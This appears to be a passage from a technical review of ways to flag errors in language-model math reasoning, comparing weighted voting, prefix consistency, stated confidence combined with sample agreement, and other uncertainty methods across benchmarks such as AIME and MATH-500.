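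Weighted and plain votes agreed in 64,566 of 65,576 cases (98.5%). In the other 1,010 cases, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The plain vote was right in at most the remaining 43.7%, so weighting raised accuracy by at least 0.2 percentage points on average. The test therefore doesn't rule out an effect, but any average benefit is too small to matter much.

This doesn't contradict the results for prefix consistency, which Althoubi didn't test. All the signals in the 280 comparisons came from existing traces, while prefix consistency generates new text to test how stable an answer is.

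The number of traces also differs. With eight traces, a small difference in weight seldom changes the winner, and chance strongly affects which answers appear at all. Iwase and colleagues drew from pools of 64 or 128 traces per problem, and their larger budgets allowed many more votes. With more votes, chance matters less, and a consistent difference in weight can overturn a wrong majority.

The statistics also measure different things. Iwase and colleagues' margins of error show how much accuracy varies when they redraw traces for the same problems, not whether the gain would appear on another set of problems. Althoubi tested whether the gains were consistent enough across problems to rule out chance. That standard is hard to meet on a benchmark as small as AIME. With 5 million tokens, PC-quadratic raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME from 90.0% to 93.0%, or about one problem in 30.

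Althoubi's signals did not include self-certainty, but weighting votes by it also made little difference in Iwase and colleagues' experiments with GPT-OSS-120B. With 1 million tokens, the weighting raised accuracy from 74.5% to 74.9% on HMMT and from 90.1% to 90.3% on AIME.

### Why a good score may not improve a vote

If a score reflects only a problem's difficulty, it gives every trace for that problem the same weight, so it can't change the vote. The ARS results are pooled AUROCs, so they don't show whether ARS would be a useful voting weight.

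Better calibration doesn't guarantee a greater improvement in voting. Iwase and colleagues report that when Taubenfeld and colleagues weighted votes by confidence scores, the best-calibrated score, a self-rating of 0 or 1, improved voting least. P(True) improved it most but was only moderately calibrated.

Even a perfect within-problem AUROC may not be enough for the right answer to win a weighted vote, because AUROC measures only the order of the scores. Suppose three traces give a wrong answer of 12 and two give the right answer, 15. If each right trace has a weight of 0.51 and each wrong one 0.50, the AUROC is 1, but the wrong answer still wins by 1.50 to 1.02. Each right trace needs more than 1.5 times the weight of a wrong one for 15 to win. PC-cubic can exceed this ratio, since its weights differ by a factor of eight.

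The best weight can also depend on the model and the benchmark. The 0-or-1 rating helped least in Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiments, but it did better than prefix consistency for GPT-OSS-20B on Brumo. With 1 million tokens, the rating reached 95.1%, compared with 93.1% for PC-cubic.

### Agreement combined with stated confidence

Someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer may not need a large vote. Del and colleagues (whose March 2026 study used GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) tested how well agreement and stated confidence flag errors with one to eight traces. Their combined score is a weighted average:

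combined score = λ · agreement + (1 − λ) · stated confidence

Stated confidence is the average rating, from 0 to 1, among the traces that gave the most frequent answer. Del and colleagues set λ to 0.5. If two traces agree and rate their answer 0.8 and 0.9, agreement is 1, stated confidence is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925.

The table shows AUROC across questions, averaged over the three models. MMLU-Pro Math has 1,351 multiple-choice questions.

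| Score | Traces | MMLU-Pro Math | GSM8K | AIME 2024 and 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.787 | 0.687 | 0.664 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.811 | 0.719 | 0.672 | 0.734 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.849 | 0.775 | 0.817 | 0.814 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.661 | 0.633 | 0.826 | 0.706 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.776 | 0.707 | 0.900 | 0.794 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.855 | 0.777 | 0.895 | 0.842 |
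| Combined | 8 | 0.887 | 0.824 | 0.941 | 0.884 |

On average, the combined score with two traces did better than either signal alone with eight. On AIME, however, agreement among eight traces was marginally better, at 0.900 against 0.895. Going from two traces to eight raised the combined score by another 0.04.

Ties probably explain much of the benefit. With two traces, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so every question on which the traces agree gets the same score. Adding the ratings ranks these questions. This would also explain why the exact value of λ hardly mattered, as long as both signals had some weight. Del and colleagues found that the correlation between the two signals was lowest with few traces and rose as they added more.

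Del and colleagues conclude that agreement performs worse than stated confidence in reasoning models. Their averages support this, but agreement was clearly better on AIME. They attribute the poor confidence ratings there partly to the prompt, which told the models to reflect on their certainty. A simpler request for a rating worked better. The AIME results are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.21 for GPT-OSS-20B's stated confidence from a single trace.

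Sampling a second trace was more effective than having the model reread its chain before rating it. The best of three rereading prompts had an average AUROC of 0.738 in mathematics, compared with 0.842 for the combined score with two traces.

It is still unclear whether a second trace is a better use of tokens than a regenerated ending. GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.881 on AIME with the combined score and 0.726 with prefix consistency, but the first figure is pooled across questions and the second is within problems. A second trace also doubles the number of tokens, while regeneration adds roughly a quarter to a third for this model. A fair comparison would score the same traces with both methods, using the same number of tokens and the same kind of AUROC.

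### How much room the benchmarks leave

All these comparisons used open models that are smaller and weaker than today's leading commercial models, but several still score close to the maximum on the mathematics benchmarks. The reasoning models Althoubi tested solved 94.8% to 96.4% of MATH-500 with one trace. In Iwase and colleagues' experiments, majority voting with Nemotron3-30B levelled off at 96.7% on AIME 2025, or 29 problems out of 30. HMMT left more room for improvement, with the best plateau at about 81%.

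Leading models probably make few errors on GSM8K, MATH-500 or AIME, and some of their apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer keys. If a model gets 99% of MATH-500 right, a detector has only five wrong answers to find, and the AUROC estimate becomes very uncertain. Voting also has almost no room to improve accuracy, as with Nemotron3-30B on AIME. Results from smaller models may not carry over to the harder problems that leading models still get wrong, so researchers would need to test the detectors on those problems.

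### Access, cost and use

The table compares the main methods by the access they need, the extra computation per answer and the uses the evidence supports. A dash means that none of the studies discussed here directly supports that use.

| Method | Access | Extra computation | Flagging one answer | Choosing among several | Locating a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | Text | One or more full traces | Yes | Yes, by majority vote | Weak |
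| Stated confidence | Text | A short rating | Yes, but depends on the model and prompt | Weak | – |
| Agreement plus stated confidence | Text | At least one full trace | Yes | – | – |
| DeepConf and self-certainty | Token probabilities | Almost none | Yes | Mixed results | – |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | A short prompt | Yes | Mixed results | – |
| Prefix consistency | Full chain, and a way to continue it | About 25–60% of a trace | Likely, but tested within problems | Yes, if voting has room to improve | – |
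| Rebuilding a step (SelfCheck) | Text of the solution | About four calls per step | Modest | Modest | Designed for this, but tested on whole solutions |
| Recovering a hidden number | Text | Several attempts per number and candidate | Possible, with a threshold on recovery | Modest | – |
| Rebuilding the question | Text of the solution | A few calls | Mainly misread questions and invented details | – | – |
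| Damaged endings (FACT-E) | Text of the solution | At least seven calls | – | Modest | – |
| Noise in activations | Control of the model's activations | Several full answers | Yes | – | – |
| Noise in weights (TokUR) | Model weights | Passes through two perturbed copies | Yes | Slight | Weak |
| Noise in embeddings | A model that accepts altered embeddings | Under a second for an 8-billion-parameter model | Yes, but weaker than agreement | – | Finds the first wrong step in 35–54% of wrong responses |
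| ARS | Hidden states, plus training with noise | Almost none after training | Yes | – | – |
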